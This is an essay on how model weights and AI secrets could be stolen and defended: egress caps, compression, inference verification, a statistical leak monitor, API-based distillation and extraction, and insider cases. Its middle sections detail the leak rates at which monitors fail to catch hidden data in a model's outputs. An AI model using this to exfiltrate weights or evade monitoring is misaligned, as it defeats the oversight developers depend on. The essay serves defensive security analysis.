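The paper's assumed traffic was high for 2024 but may be about right now. The assumption is that 100 million users each receive 10 pages a day, which comes to 500 billion words, or 3 TB of text, for the whole service. That is five times the number of words Sam Altman gave for OpenAI in 2024. At Altman's figure, stealing the model would take 938 days even with the most compression. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimated OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text a day, and a commenter on the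 post put the range at 1 to 10 TB per data center.

Sending users pictures and sound changes the estimate more than compressing the weights does. If each user also receives one image a day, stealing the uncompressed weights takes 118 days, and stealing them compressed 32-fold takes less than four. This is the case that fits the paper's claim that compression cuts the time "from months to days". With half an hour of video per user, even the uncompressed weights could be stolen in under four hours. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model's servers from the ones that send media to users, so that the limit on data leaving the model's servers only has to allow for text.

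Defenders can use compression too. Rinberg reports that models tuned to a subject can losslessly compress chatbot answers to about 9% of their size. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of daily answers, he estimates that this would raise the minimum time needed to steal the model from one day to about ten. A company that lowers its cap on outgoing data to match gains more than a thief does by compressing the weights from 4 bits to 2, which halves their size.

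### What changes for an insider

Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker "is not a physical insider", because such a person could copy the weights to a USB drive. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which studies a similar attack, also excludes physical theft. Their figures therefore have little bearing on a technician or an administrator who can plug in a drive, for whom compression would save perhaps an hour of copying.

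Compression helps an insider only where a rule or device limits how much data they can take. Kimi K3's published 1.56 TB doesn't fit on a 1 TB memory card, but at 2.5 bits per parameter it would shrink to 875 GB and fit. Under RAND's suggested cap of 5% of the published file per year, stealing the 875 GB version would take 11 years, compared with 20 for the published file. At half a bit per parameter, it would take a little over two years, but the model might not be useful.

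RAND's advice to treat weights as at least ten times smaller than their size in memory is fairly sound, because a cap set this way allows for most of what is known about compression. A tenfold reduction takes a 16-bit copy to 1.6 bits per parameter, where most published methods already noticeably degrade the model. It takes a model that its developer stores at 4 bits to 0.4 bits, and no model compressed that far has a convincing test score.

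To compress the model well, the insider also needs hours of processor time on machines that can read the full weights, which could expose him. Brown and colleagues leave this risk out of their time estimate. Someone whose job is to make models cheaper to run would have an innocent reason for such work. He might not need to compress anything himself, since a company that tests compressed versions probably has several in storage, and access rules that cover only the original file would not protect those copies.

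### Making the weights harder to steal or easier to trace

Brown and colleagues tried three defenses that change the weights. For one, which makes the weights harder to compress, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens with a penalty for the regularities that compression exploits. This made the compressed model 3 to 10% larger, which would add 6 to 19 days to the 188-day theft.

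In *Towards Quantization-Adversarial Reparameterizations*, Ma rewrote a model's weights so that the model behaved almost normally at 16 bits but failed an easy arithmetic test after standard quantization. A thief might still repair the model by retraining it afterwards. The operator would also have to give up the cheaper 4-bit version or keep an unprotected copy for its own use.

Greenblatt also proposed regularly rearranging the weights as a defense. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could convert pieces copied at different times back to a common form. They needed few resources to restore a single layer, though relearning a whole model at once was much harder. Adding noise raised the attacker's reconstruction error by nearly 50%, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and the researchers expected a skilled attacker to filter the noise out. Rearrangement may still slow a thief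 down and create extra work, so it has some value alongside a cap.

They considered forensic watermarks the most promising. A watermark is a hidden pattern of tiny changes to the weights. In this case, it recorded when and where the company had made the copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second. They could still read the whole message without errors after the model was trained further on 1.2 million tokens.

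That test is mild compared with the main experiment, in which the thief compresses the weights drastically and then retrains on up to a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in the test. Brown and colleagues didn't report whether the watermark survives that compression and retraining, and they say they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. *T2S* (2026) offers some encouragement, since a different watermark in image-recognition models withstood rounding to as few as 4 bits, though it degraded significantly when the researchers trained a new model from the marked one.

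A watermark may deter an insider who fears discovery, though it doesn't slow the theft. If every server's copy carries a different mark, investigators who find the weights online can tell which copy leaked and check who had access to it at the time. The people who load the copies should therefore not control the marks. Investigators can read the mark only if they obtain the stolen weights, which is unlikely if a foreign government keeps them on its own machines.

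## Can weights be leaked slowly without being noticed?

A thief who can't shrink the file further can take it in small pieces over a long time. Sending less each day makes the theft harder to notice, but it also takes more days. Each day brings some risk of discovery, and the model may be out of date before the thief has the last piece.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) sorts leaks by speed. A fast leak is over before anyone can react. In the paper's example, an attacker controls 10,000 servers and has each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights. For Kimi K3, that is 156 MB per server, which takes about 12 seconds at 100 Mb/s. An intermediate leak takes days or weeks, long enough for a security team to step in if alerted. A slow leak takes months or years, and the model may not be worth much by the time the thief has all of it.

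The best argument for capping uploads is that only an automatic limit can stop a fast leak. A cap forces the thief to slow down. If the chance of discovery stayed at 0.1% a day, as Brown and colleagues assumed, a 188-day theft would usually succeed and a 6,000-day theft almost never would. But a thief who sends less each day is also harder to spot on any given day, so a slow theft may still succeed.

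### Running the answers again

A company can block every kind of traffic from a server except its answers, and a compromised server can hide data in those answers. The company can scan them for long strings of numbers, or for text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. Rinberg and colleagues expect a capable thief to get past both filters, because answers that carry hidden data can still read normally.

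Their alternative, inference verification, relies on the way a model picks its words. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then chooses one using random numbers. These numbers all follow from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who runs the same model on the same question with the same seed should get almost exactly the same answer, so a server that has slipped something else into the text gives itself away. The check has three steps:

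1. The system that passes answers to users logs every question and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and software.
2. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample from the log and works out which tokens an honest server would have chosen.
3. The security team looks into answers that differ too much.

Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the second server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. It also needs to check only a sample. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If only 0.01% do, the sample has to be about 46,000, which is still small for a service with millions of users. Recognizing the hidden data in a sampled answer is harder than getting that answer into the sample.

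Honest answers don't match perfectly either. Processors round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can change with how busy the machine is. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens could have come out differently. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the answers diverged. About 5% of the points on this map had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% for a small Llama model on their own machine. Answers probably vary more on a busy commercial service than in a laboratory test, and that variation makes leaked weights harder to detect.

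### How much still gets through

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They counted how many different tokens the verifier would accept at each point, rather than simulating a particular theft, so their result limits the hidden data whatever method the thief uses. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long.

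The 200-fold figure overstates the protection in one respect. Full capacity seems to mean that the server can send any token, which is about 16 bits per token. Such text would be gibberish, and the simple filters would catch it. A thief who has to write sensible answers might hide about 1 bit per token, close to the information content that Redwood Research measured in its compression test. If so, the verifier's ceiling of 0.5% of full capacity, or 0.08 bits per token, slows him down by a factor of about 12. But 0.08 bits is an upper limit, and a real thief would probably get less.

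In the paper's main example, a 1 TB model runs on a service with "1000Gb" of traffic a day, and verification extends the time needed to steal it from about one day to more than 200. "Gb" is presumably a slip for "GB", because those times are right for 1,000 gigabytes. At 1,000 gigabits (125 GB) a day, the theft would take 8 days without verification and 1,600 with it. At 1,000 GB a day, a thief limited to 0.5% of traffic gets 5 GB a day and needs 312 days to steal Kimi K3.

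The paper also gives two figures for the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the verifier wrongly flags. The rate is below 10⁻² (1%) in the summary and 10⁻² percent (0.01%) in the introduction. The charts show the rate in percent, so the summary is probably missing a percent sign. Even at 0.01%, a service that writes 133 billion tokens a day, as OpenAI did in early 2024, would produce 13 million false flags a day if it checked every token, which is too many for people to review. The company therefore has to combine many flags before it acts, and the 2025 paper leaves open how.

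### Adding up weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a way to combine them. Warr works at Anthropic and is also an author of the 2025 paper. Their monitor first measures how often honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch, meaning one that rounding errors don't easily explain. It then effectively bets that the server is cheating. The bettor starts with one dollar, and after each answer the monitor multiplies his money by

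1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The rate q is the highest plausible share of honest answers with such a mismatch, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets using only earlier answers. If q is 10% and the monitor bets the maximum it allows itself, λ is 5. A suspicious answer then multiplies the money by 5.5, and a clean one halves it. Even if 10% of an honest server's answers are suspicious, the average multiplier is 1 (0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1), so the bettor can't expect to get richer.

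The alarm goes off when the bettor has 200 dollars. A bettor with no advantage has at most a 1 in 200 chance of getting there, no matter how long he plays. The risk of having measured q badly adds another 0.5%, so the chance of any false alarm stays below 1% over the monitor's whole life. The real monitor runs seven such bets, each for a different degree of suspicion, and averages them.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each model and type of theft. When the thief didn't know the seed, the monitor caught him in every stream on all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can make his changes look much more like rounding errors. The table shows how many bits per token such a thief hid and how often the monitor caught him within 250 answers.

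| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits, 0% caught | 0.018 bits, 46% | 0.036 bits, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits, 6% | 0.026 bits, 100% | 0.047 bits, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 bits, 0% | 0.024 bits, 0% | 0.046 bits, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.017 bits, 0% | 0.030 bits, 0% |

The two models at the bottom are mixtures of experts, like Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4. Their honest answers had three to four times as many mismatches per token as those of the other two models, which made it easier for the thief to hide data. Small rounding errors may have larger effects in these models by changing which experts they use. The researchers acknowledge that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause, but the result is worrying for the largest models.

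No honest stream set off the alarm. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues turned the 2025 rule into an alarm that goes off at the first token it classes as dangerous. That alarm flagged between 98% and 100% of the honest streams and never caught the thief who didn't know the seed. The comparison isn't quite fair to the older paper, which never proposed such an alarm, but it shows how a low error rate per token adds up over a long stream. A stream of 250 answers contains at least 50,000 tokens, so even an error rate of 0.01% should produce about five false flags.

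### Does patience pay?

The results for Qwen3-32B suggest that leaking more slowly helps the thief a little. At 0.047 bits per token, the monitor typically needed 30 answers to catch the thief, who had got about 80 bytes out by then. At 0.026 bits per token, roughly half the rate, it typically needed 85 answers, and the thief had got out about 120 bytes, or 50% more. This is statistically expected, because halving a small signal roughly quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it but only doubles the time needed to steal a given amount.

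Still, 120 bytes is a tiny fraction of the 1.56 TB in Kimi K3's weights. To take the whole file, a thief would have to leak it slowly enough that the monitor never detects the leak. At 0.03 bits per token, the fastest rate that went entirely undetected, this would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Even if the thief controlled every answer, producing that many tokens would take more than eight years at OpenAI's early 2024 output, or about four months at the 10¹⁴ tokens a month guessed for Google in 2025.

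A real monitor would see billions of answers, not 250, and could measure the honest rate much more precisely than this one, whose rate came from only 125 answers. The thief could then leak less without being noticed. But the guarantee about false alarms holds only while the users' questions and the software stay much the same, so the company has to measure again after many updates. It also has to be sure that nobody is leaking while it measures, because the monitor would treat a leak already under way as normal.

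Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues concede that keeping a thief to undetectable rates may make stealing the weights impractically slow but doesn't protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 30 answers at the unnoticed rate. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who has copied an encrypted backup only needs to get the key out. The size of the weights is then no barrier, because the terabytes have already left by another route, perhaps on an old drive that everyone believed to be unreadable. Backups should therefore have keys that the inference servers never hold.

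### Whom the checks miss

Both papers deal with a compromised server whose answers go through a trusted checkpoint. Rinberg and colleagues leave out physical theft, uploads through a developer's laptop, and hidden signals such as the timing of answers. A researcher who copies files from her account, or a technician who carries out a drive, doesn't need the model's answers to steal the weights.

The method is useful against an administrator of the inference servers who has no other way to get the weights out. It fails if the administrator also runs the log or the verification server, or can predict which answers that server will sample. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using several verification servers run by independent teams. Each server only has to report whether an answer passed, so the company can set a separate, very strict cap on its outgoing data.

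For staff accounts, the nearest equivalent is to count how much data each person sends out and raise an alarm when the amount is unusual. This works even if the thief encrypts the files, because encryption doesn't hide their size. If a researcher who normally sends out 1 GB a day sends Kimi K3 in a single day, her traffic is more than 1,500 times its usual level. If she spreads it over 250 working days, she sends 6.2 GB a day and never sets off an alarm set at 10 GB. The company can catch her by adding up the traffic over longer periods. In a quarter she would send about 390 GB, compared with her usual total of a little over 60 GB.

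Monitoring transfer volume is much less useful for catching people whose jobs involve moving large files, as Snowden's did, and it doesn't detect a drive carried out by hand. It is also little help in detecting theft of small files, such as the confidential documents that the Google engineer Linwei Ding uploaded over about a year.

Lower thresholds catch slower leaks but raise more false alarms. Suppose a company monitors 2,000 people and wrongly flags each of them on one working day in a thousand. That makes about 500 false alarms a year. If the monitor does catch an employee stealing, the investigators have probably heard hundreds of innocent explanations by then. If the company watches only the 50 people who can read the whole file, the same error rate gives 12 or 13 false alarms a year, few enough to investigate each one properly. False-alarm rates are harder to calculate for people than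 for servers, because people's work varies from week to week far more than a processor's rounding does.

### How fast does a stolen model lose value?

The research organization Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of what models can do. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. The lag had grown slightly since October 2025, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

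On average, then, a thief who takes more than four months to copy the weights gets a model no better than one that is free to download. A company that wants to keep its lead can aim for an egress cap low enough to make the theft take longer than that.

The lead over other closed models is shorter. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top spot on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The relevant gap may be longer for a rival government. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The table shows how fast a thief would have to copy a closed model of Kimi K3's size to finish within each of these periods, starting on the day of its release.

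| The model's advantage ends when | Time | Data per day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model takes the lead | 7 weeks | 32 GB | 2.9 Mb/s |
| Open models catch up | 4 months | 13 GB | 1.2 Mb/s |
| Chinese models catch up | 7 months | 7.3 GB | 0.7 Mb/s |

An insider may have longer than seven weeks, because he can start leaking the weights while the model is still in internal use. A model also still has value after it drops to second place. The seven-week figure mostly reflects how closely the leading companies follow one another.

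The four-month figure is also uncertain. Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months, according to Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models. The lag in real work may be different because, as the newsletter cautions, such comparisons test models in simple, standardized setups and not in the coding tools they were trained to use.

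### Capabilities that don't expire

A stolen model can still be dangerous after a newer one is released, as Nevo pointed out. If a model with its refusals removed can help someone make a biological weapon on the day of its release, it can still do so five years later. A leak that takes 312 days is therefore as useful for this purpose as one that takes a day.

The four-month lag of open models is a measure of general ability, and their knowledge of pathogens could lag further behind. Their developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to release a model at all. If they take such precautions, a stolen copy could remain the only capable model without safeguards for years. Open models may still gain the same skill four months later, in which case the theft would add little, though that would be bad news for reasons unrelated to theft.

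A stolen model's ability to break into computers probably loses some of its value over time. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws on its own, so that they could fix their bugs before its public release. The July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model came out. A thief who stole an equally strong model a year later would find many of those flaws fixed, though plenty of organizations are slow to install updates. Defenses against a new disease may not exist, and those that do take much longer to spread than a software fix.

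Developers therefore have to protect some models long after customers have stopped using them. This should be easier than protecting the current model, since a retired model no longer sends answers to customers, so the machines that store it don't need an outgoing connection.

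## What can an insider take that is small?

Traffic caps, device bans and searches protect model weights mainly because the weights file is so large. AI companies also own things small enough to email, and a competitor would pay a great deal for some of them. An insider who can't get 1.56 TB past the controls may instead take a smaller model, the code that trained the large one, or his own knowledge of how his employer made it.

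### Seven targets

The table ranks seven targets by their value to a rival laboratory that has its own researchers and data centers. The order is partly guesswork, and other thieves would rank the targets differently. A small terrorist group, for instance, could not use training code, but it could rent a machine and run a stolen model.

| Value | Target | Example of size | What the rival still needs |
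|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full weights | 1.56 TB (Kimi K3) | Hardware to run the model |
| 2 | Know-how | Nothing to carry | Data, processors and time to train a model |
| 3 | Source code | 400 MB | The same, and people who understand the code |
| 4 | A smaller distilled model | 13.5 GB to 160 GB | Very little, but the model is weaker |
| 5 | Part of the weights | 780 GB for half of Kimi K3 | The other half, or an expensive repair |
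| 6 | Architecture | A few kilobytes | Nearly everything else |
| 7 | Fine-tuning add-on | 35 MB and up | The exact model it belongs to |

The figure for source code assumes 10 million lines of 40 characters each, or 400 MB. That is probably an overestimate for the training code alone, and it still fits on a CD. A written description of the architecture takes a page or two, or about 3 to 6 KB.

A fine-tuning add-on is a small set of extra numbers that changes how a finished model behaves. The usual method, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and adds two thin tables of numbers beside each large table of weights. A table of 8,000 by 8,000 holds 64 million weights. At rank 16, a common setting, the two thin tables beside it hold a total of 16 × (8,000 + 8,000) = 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% of 64 million. The 2021 paper that introduced LoRA reported an add-on of 35 MB for GPT-3, whose weights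 took up 350 GB.

The add-on comes last in the table because it is useless without the model it modifies. It would rank higher if the thief already had that model. This applies when a company builds its product on an open model, because anyone can download the base model and the add-on may hold most of what the company contributed.

For an established company, know-how may be the most valuable thing an insider can take. The company can't easily sell access to a stolen model, since customers or former employees might recognize it, but it can quietly use a stolen technique in every later model it trains. Full weights still seem more valuable to a rival that is years behind, because it can use them immediately.

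### The laboratory's own small models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own models because small ones are cheaper to run. A student with 27 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 27 × 10^9 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB. DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 160 GB, is large for a distilled model.

A cap designed for the flagship model protects a small model much less. RAND's example cap of 5% of the weights per year would allow 78 GB a year for Kimi K3. An insider could take the 13.5 GB student in about nine weeks under that cap, and in about eight days under the 50 GB a month that RAND suggests for SL5. The company could base the cap on the smallest model it wants to protect, but small models often generate the most text for customers, so they also need the most outbound bandwidth.

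The more closely the student matches the teacher, the less a thief would lose by taking the student. The best public measurement is from January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and several students. DeepSeek trained the students on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions by R1. The table gives the scores DeepSeek reported on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

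| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 336 GB | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student based on Llama | 70 billion | 35 GB | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student based on Qwen | 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student based on Qwen | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |

The student with 32 billion parameters is 21 times smaller than R1 and reached about 90% of its scores. The smallest student in the table fits on a DVD but reached only 57% of R1's programming score. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter model to reason by trial and error, without R1's solutions. After a long training run, it scored only 47.0 on the mathematics competition, lower than the student of the same size trained on R1's answers.

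These results probably overstate how well distillation works. The students were already capable models from Alibaba and Meta before DeepSeek trained them further, and all three tests consist of short problems whose answers a program can check. Compressed models that did well on such tests sometimes did much worse on long programming tasks, and small students may have the same weakness.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, of distilling Claude. K3 later roughly matched Claude Fable 5 on a test of command-line work, though not on several others. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of that performance, if any, came from Claude's answers rather than Moonshot's own work. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it isn't an example of a small copy.

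### Distilling inside the laboratory

A thief with access to the company's machines could distill the flagship model and take only the small copy. In his proposal for Redwood Research, Greenblatt thought this would be really hard to do unnoticed. The training would occupy many processors for a while, and perhaps only some in the building would have the fast links that training needs. The thief would also have to set up the whole training run.

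He concluded that this isn't clearly easier than training one's own model, unless processors have become extremely scarce. A thief who can use the company's internal code could probably steal the code too and run it elsewhere. Staying would give the thief only the stolen processor time and the head start that comes from a teacher model.

The argument works well for a student model trained from scratch. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 27 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens require 1.6 × 10^24 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one processor would need about 47,000 days, and 1,000 processors would need a month and a half. Someone would notice a job that large and ask who was running it.

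DeepSeek's student models, however, started from existing open models. Training such a model on 10 billion tokens of the teacher's answers takes a thousandth of the computation, or about six days on eight processors. Generating the answers takes more processor time, but the total may look like an ordinary experiment at a company that runs hundreds of them. Greenblatt was thinking of hackers, whereas an employee whose job is to make small models already has the permissions, the code and a good explanation for the activity.

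Such an employee could take the model's answers and train the student model at home instead of at work, since ten billion tokens of text take up about 45 GB. A company that guards its weights therefore has a reason to guard the model's stored answers too, particularly its full reasoning, which customers often can't see.

Greenblatt's method of compressing answers puts a weaker model, trained to imitate the strong one, in the less protected outer data center. Closer imitation improves the compression but also makes the weaker model more attractive to a thief. It may still be a fairly poor substitute for the strong model, because predicting the next token of a good answer is easier than writing the whole answer. The company would have to test the weaker model after training it, because a model that was harmless before this training might not be afterward.

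### Distilling through the public service

Outsiders can distill a model too, by sending it questions as customers. On June 10, 2026, Anthropic accused people connected to Alibaba of doing this, in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory Qwen used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5.

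Anthropic called this the largest distillation attack it knew of against its models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic said the operators targeted Claude's most valuable skills, including software engineering and long autonomous tasks. The February accusation against Moonshot also covered DeepSeek and MiniMax, and Anthropic put the three companies' combined total at more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts.

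The 28.8 million exchanges averaged about 26 per account per day across 25,000 accounts and 45 days. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so no single account had to look unusual. The total was about 640,000 exchanges a day. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long (a guess), that is 0.64 billion tokens a day, half a percent of what OpenAI was producing in early 2024.

At that length, all the answers would take up about 130 GB, a twelfth of the size of Kimi K3's weights. At 12,000 tokens each, which is plausible for long programming tasks, they would take up as much space as the weights. A cap on outbound traffic doesn't help in either case, because the data leaves as answers to customers, which the company's connection was built to deliver. Inference verification wouldn't detect this either, because the answers are exactly what an honest server would send.

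Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Standard carried. It also had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang interviewed Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said that distillation was a common technique throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" to hold back Chinese competitors.

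Tian is right that the technique is common, and American companies use it on their own models. Anthropic's complaint is about using it on somebody else's model without permission. Its case is weaker on attribution, because the count of exchanges and the link to Alibaba both come from Anthropic itself. Even an accurate count wouldn't show how much Qwen's models improved. Anthropic was also asking Congress for help at the time, which gave it a reason to stress the scale.

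Before the letter, the White House had issued an April 2026 memo warning foreign entities about industrial-scale efforts to harvest American AI systems, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. Anthropic claimed that Alibaba continued despite the memo.

For now, the government may be able to do little more than issue warnings. Fortune (2026) points out that export controls restrict chips and foreign access to software, but that sending a model questions over the internet doesn't count as exporting it. Anthropic asked Congress to penalize Chinese laboratories that distill American models, help American companies share information about such campaigns, and close loopholes that give Chinese laboratories access to advanced chips. Restricting chips makes sense even after the data has been taken, because a laboratory still needs them to train the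 student model. It would also restrict much research that has nothing to do with Claude.

None of this requires an insider, but one could make it easier by exempting certain accounts from monitoring. An insider could also tell the people who run those accounts which patterns the company looks for, and that information could fit in a text message.

### A fraction of the weights

Half of Kimi K3's file is 780 GB, far larger than any of the student models in DeepSeek's table, but it is probably worth less than the better ones. It would be missing layers, so it would need further training before it could write sensible text, while the student models run as they are.

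A fragment of the weights is more useful as a source of information about the model's design. The shapes of the tables in a single layer show how wide the model is and, in a mixture of experts, how many experts the layer has. A thief who wanted only these facts would do better to take the page that describes the architecture, but even a failed theft of the weights can reveal them.

Outsiders have copied one part of some models without access to the weights file. In March 2024, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, using only answers from a public interface. The final layer converts the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token.

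The attack also revealed the width of the two models, 1,024 and 2,048. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, their final layers have roughly 51 million and 102 million weights, or 100 MB and 200 MB at 16 bits. The weights that Carlini and his colleagues recovered differ from the real ones by an unknown linear transformation. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, would cost less than $2,000.

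The researchers got none of the other layers, so they couldn't run the models. In a model with a trillion parameters, a width of 8,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the final layer has 800 million weights, which is 0.08% of the total. The width was probably the more interesting result for a competitor, because it allows a better guess at a model's size when the developer keeps that secret. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The experiment doesn't suggest that the same method could recover the other layers, and the paper didn't claim that it could.

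### What people carry in their heads

A researcher who takes no files when she leaves still knows which ideas worked. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier study of model weights to this problem. It defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems.

Their main argument is that such insights can't be locked in one place. A company can keep its weights on a few central servers and control who reads them, but its insights are spread across code on researchers' machines, documents, chat messages, and the memories of researchers and executives. They can leak through a conversation or when the wrong person sees a screen. The best insights are often compact, easy to pass on, and useful in many models, which makes them both more valuable and harder to protect.

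Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate of how much such ideas matter. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 per year. A laboratory two years behind on techniques would therefore need about eight times as much computation for the same result. The estimate covers progress across the whole field, much of which researchers published at the time, so it doesn't measure the value of one company's secrets. Companies publish less now, so secret know-how may account for a larger share of current progress.

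The number of people also matters. If each person has a 99.9% chance of being honest, a group of 50 who can read the full weights has about a 5% chance of including a thief. For a group of 1,000 employees who know the important techniques, the chance is 63%. These figures exclude people who leak something by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which insights could leak, and the experts they consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Casual talk and conference presentations were a major concern.

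The main defense they recommend is to divide up the knowledge, so that fewer people know the complete method and fewer machines store it. They describe five security levels for insights, to go with RAND's five for weights. The first two are close to what well-run companies already do. The third adds an insider-threat program and formal rules for classifying information, and they think frontier companies could probably start on it now.

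The fourth and fifth levels may include shielded facilities, background checks to government standards, and restrictions on whom researchers may talk to and where they may travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to conflict with productivity more than measures that protect weights do. A rule about ideas affects nearly every conversation at work, rather than mainly the people who handle one file. Some of these measures might also need the government's help.

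They don't say which insights deserve this much protection, and suggest that a company could reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights. That may well be the best most companies can do, but competitors would probably still learn the general ideas behind a model fairly soon, however well the company guards its weights.

The limits of memory give the company some protection. A researcher can remember the central idea of a method and perhaps a dozen of the settings that made it work. She is unlikely to remember the results of several hundred failed experiments, which would save a rival a lot of money. For those she needs documents, and taking documents can leave a trace. The law makes a similar distinction, though not a very clear one. In California, which voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, a researcher may take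 her general skill to a new job but not her employer's trade secrets.

### Three cases

Three court cases involving Google, xAI and OpenAI show what insiders at AI companies took or allegedly took. According to the public record, none of these insiders needed to move a model's weights.

Linwei Ding was a software engineer on the team that ran Google's AI supercomputers. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm*, prosecutors accused him in 2024 of uploading 500 files from his work laptop to the cloud between May 2022 and May 2023, in a way that avoided immediate detection. They said a Chinese technology company secretly paid him $14,800 a month for most of that time. Prosecutors later put the number of files at more than 1,000, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

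Ding's thousand files in a year come to about four per working day. If they averaged 10 MB, which is large for a document, the total was 10 GB, and he could have stayed within the quota of 1 GB a month that RAND suggests for a researcher. The files described how Google's system worked and included software for coordinating its machines. Ding also sought money for his own company, and told investors in Beijing that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. These files are more useful to a rival who wants to build such a platform than any model that Google trained on it.

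The second case is a civil suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed in August 2025 against its former engineer Xuechen Li. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files to his own storage before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Soon afterwards, a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. Such an order keeps things as they are during a case and doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

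The most recent case involves sound recordings. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a recorder that OpenAI staff found on September 30, 2026, behind a television in a conference room for executives. Meetings there often covered unpublished research and product plans. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on October 9. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that this model of recorder sells for $24. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

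In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that dozens of these recorded conversations at OpenAI in September, many about possible trade secrets. Prosecutors also found a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership, and said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government.

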